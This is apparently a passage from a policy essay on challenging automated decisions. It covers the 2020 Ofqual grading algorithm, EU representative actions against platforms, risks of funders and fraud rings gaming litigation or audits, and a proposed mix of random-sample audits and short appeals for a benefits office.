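When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust them. In larger classes, it mostly gave out grades in rank order to match the school's recent results, after allowing for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. A brilliant pupil could miss out on a top grade because the school had rarely got them. About 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places, came out lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils in very small classes kept their estimated grades, which favoured private schools.

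A pupil could not appeal against the algorithm, and her school could do so only on narrow grounds. But anyone could protest, and campaigners also threatened to sue. They needed little inside knowledge, because pupils across the country got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' estimates. Ofqual also published its method that day. People received Robodebt notices separately and often felt ashamed, which made the fault the notices shared much harder to see.

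Four days later, the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's estimate and the algorithm's grade. Some pupils had already lost their university places. The share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about 25% the year before to about 38%. The collective remedy was fast, but dropping the unfair algorithm also removed the check on generous estimates. Pupils with strict teachers gained least, and schools that had inflated their estimates, whether optimistically or deliberately, kept the benefit.

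### Representative actions in EU law

The SyRI groups relied on Dutch law, but every EU country must now offer something similar for consumers. Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved bodies such as consumer associations can sue businesses for breaking EU laws listed in the directive. They can ask a court to stop a practice without individual consumers' permission or proof that anyone lost money. They can also seek refunds or compensation, and each country decides whether its residents must opt in.

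The laws listed in the EU's Representative Actions Directive include the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and now the AI Act, so a consumer association could sue a lender over its automated refusals. The AI Act will add little to such a case until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. A benefits claimant or job applicant generally can't use the directive, because it protects consumers against businesses.

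Most of the early cases against automated systems concern social media. In 2025 the Dutch foundation SOMI sued TikTok and X in Berlin, seeking damages for German users over the platforms' handling of data and their recommendation systems. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under Dutch law, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple, lasting way to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. Users received no money from the ruling, and Bits of Freedom did not have to prove how the algorithm had affected any individual user.

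### How adversaries could use the same route

Combining many small claims makes good cases affordable, but it can also make weak ones worth funding. Suppose a scoring error costs 50,000 people 200 each, and an investor pays for the lawsuit in return for a quarter of any award, or 2.5 million if the case succeeds in full. If each side spends 500,000 and the loser pays both bills, then by the deposit formula from the earlier section, the case is worth funding above a 29% chance of success. With 500,000 people affected, that threshold drops to about 4%. A large company may then pay to settle a poor case, as in mass arbitration.

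Funders also have their own interests. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder is fighting over its share of the payout.

A competitor might fund a case to weaken a rival's fraud checks, or a fraud ring might set up a consumer group to attack them. The EU directive bars funding by a competitor of the defendant and lets courts examine where the money comes from. To sue in another country, a group must also show a year of genuine public activity, though a patient attacker could wait that long.

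Lawsuits can also expose the rule to people who want to game it, if a court orders the lender to hand over its weights. The court could let only an independent expert see them, or follow the Dutch example and hold unexplained secrecy against the lender without forcing disclosure. So far, challengers have more often received too little information than too much. In Australia, Grata Fund lost a freedom-of-information case over documents used to justify Robodebt.

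Attackers who can't influence which cases are randomly sampled can still change the pool those cases come from. Suppose 1,000 of the office's 10,000 refusals are wrong. If a fraud ring then files 5,000 fake applications and the office rightly refuses them all, the measured error rate falls from 10% to 6.7%. Sampling only applicants with verified identities would prevent most of this.

### A random sample and a short appeal for everyone

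The office with 2,000 staff hours could spend 800 of them checking 400 random refusals for two hours each. That would leave about 15 minutes for each of its 5,000 appeals. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of errors in two hours, 60% in 24 minutes and 50% in 15. The table compares this split with spending all the hours on appeals, which would allow 24 minutes each. For the last column, suppose also that half of all mistakes come from a single software fault, that the sample reveals it, and that the office reruns every affected file.

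| Use of 2,000 staff hours | Mistakes corrected if they have separate causes | Mistakes corrected if half share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| All on appeals | About 290 | About 290 |
| 800 on the sample, 1,200 on appeals | About 270 | About 630 |

The sample has little downside when mistakes are unrelated and helps a great deal when they are related. The comparison assumes that nobody reading individual appeals notices the shared fault. A good office might notice it, but Robodebt shows that an agency can lose hundreds of similar cases without acting on them.

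An outside body should draw the sample after the decisions are final, so that staff can't take extra care over the files it will check. It should also define what counts as an error. If it finds that 30% of refusals of seasonal workers are wrong, compared with 5% of other refusals, the office can give seasonal workers' appeals a full review.

Complaints can still point to a fault that the main sample is too small to detect. If 300 seasonal workers complain in a week, the outside body could check 100 refusals drawn from all seasonal workers, including those who didn't complain. Campaign organisers could trigger this check but not decide its result. To keep them from repeatedly tying up staff, the office could allow only one such check a year on the same ground, unless the rule changes or new evidence appears.

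Everyone else should keep the short appeal, in which they get a copy of the data the office used and can send a one-page reply that a person reads. If that person finds a specific mistake or a plausible reason for an exception, the case should get the full two hours. This guarantee should hold even for groups with a low error rate, because a 2% rate still means 20 wrong refusals in every 1,000.
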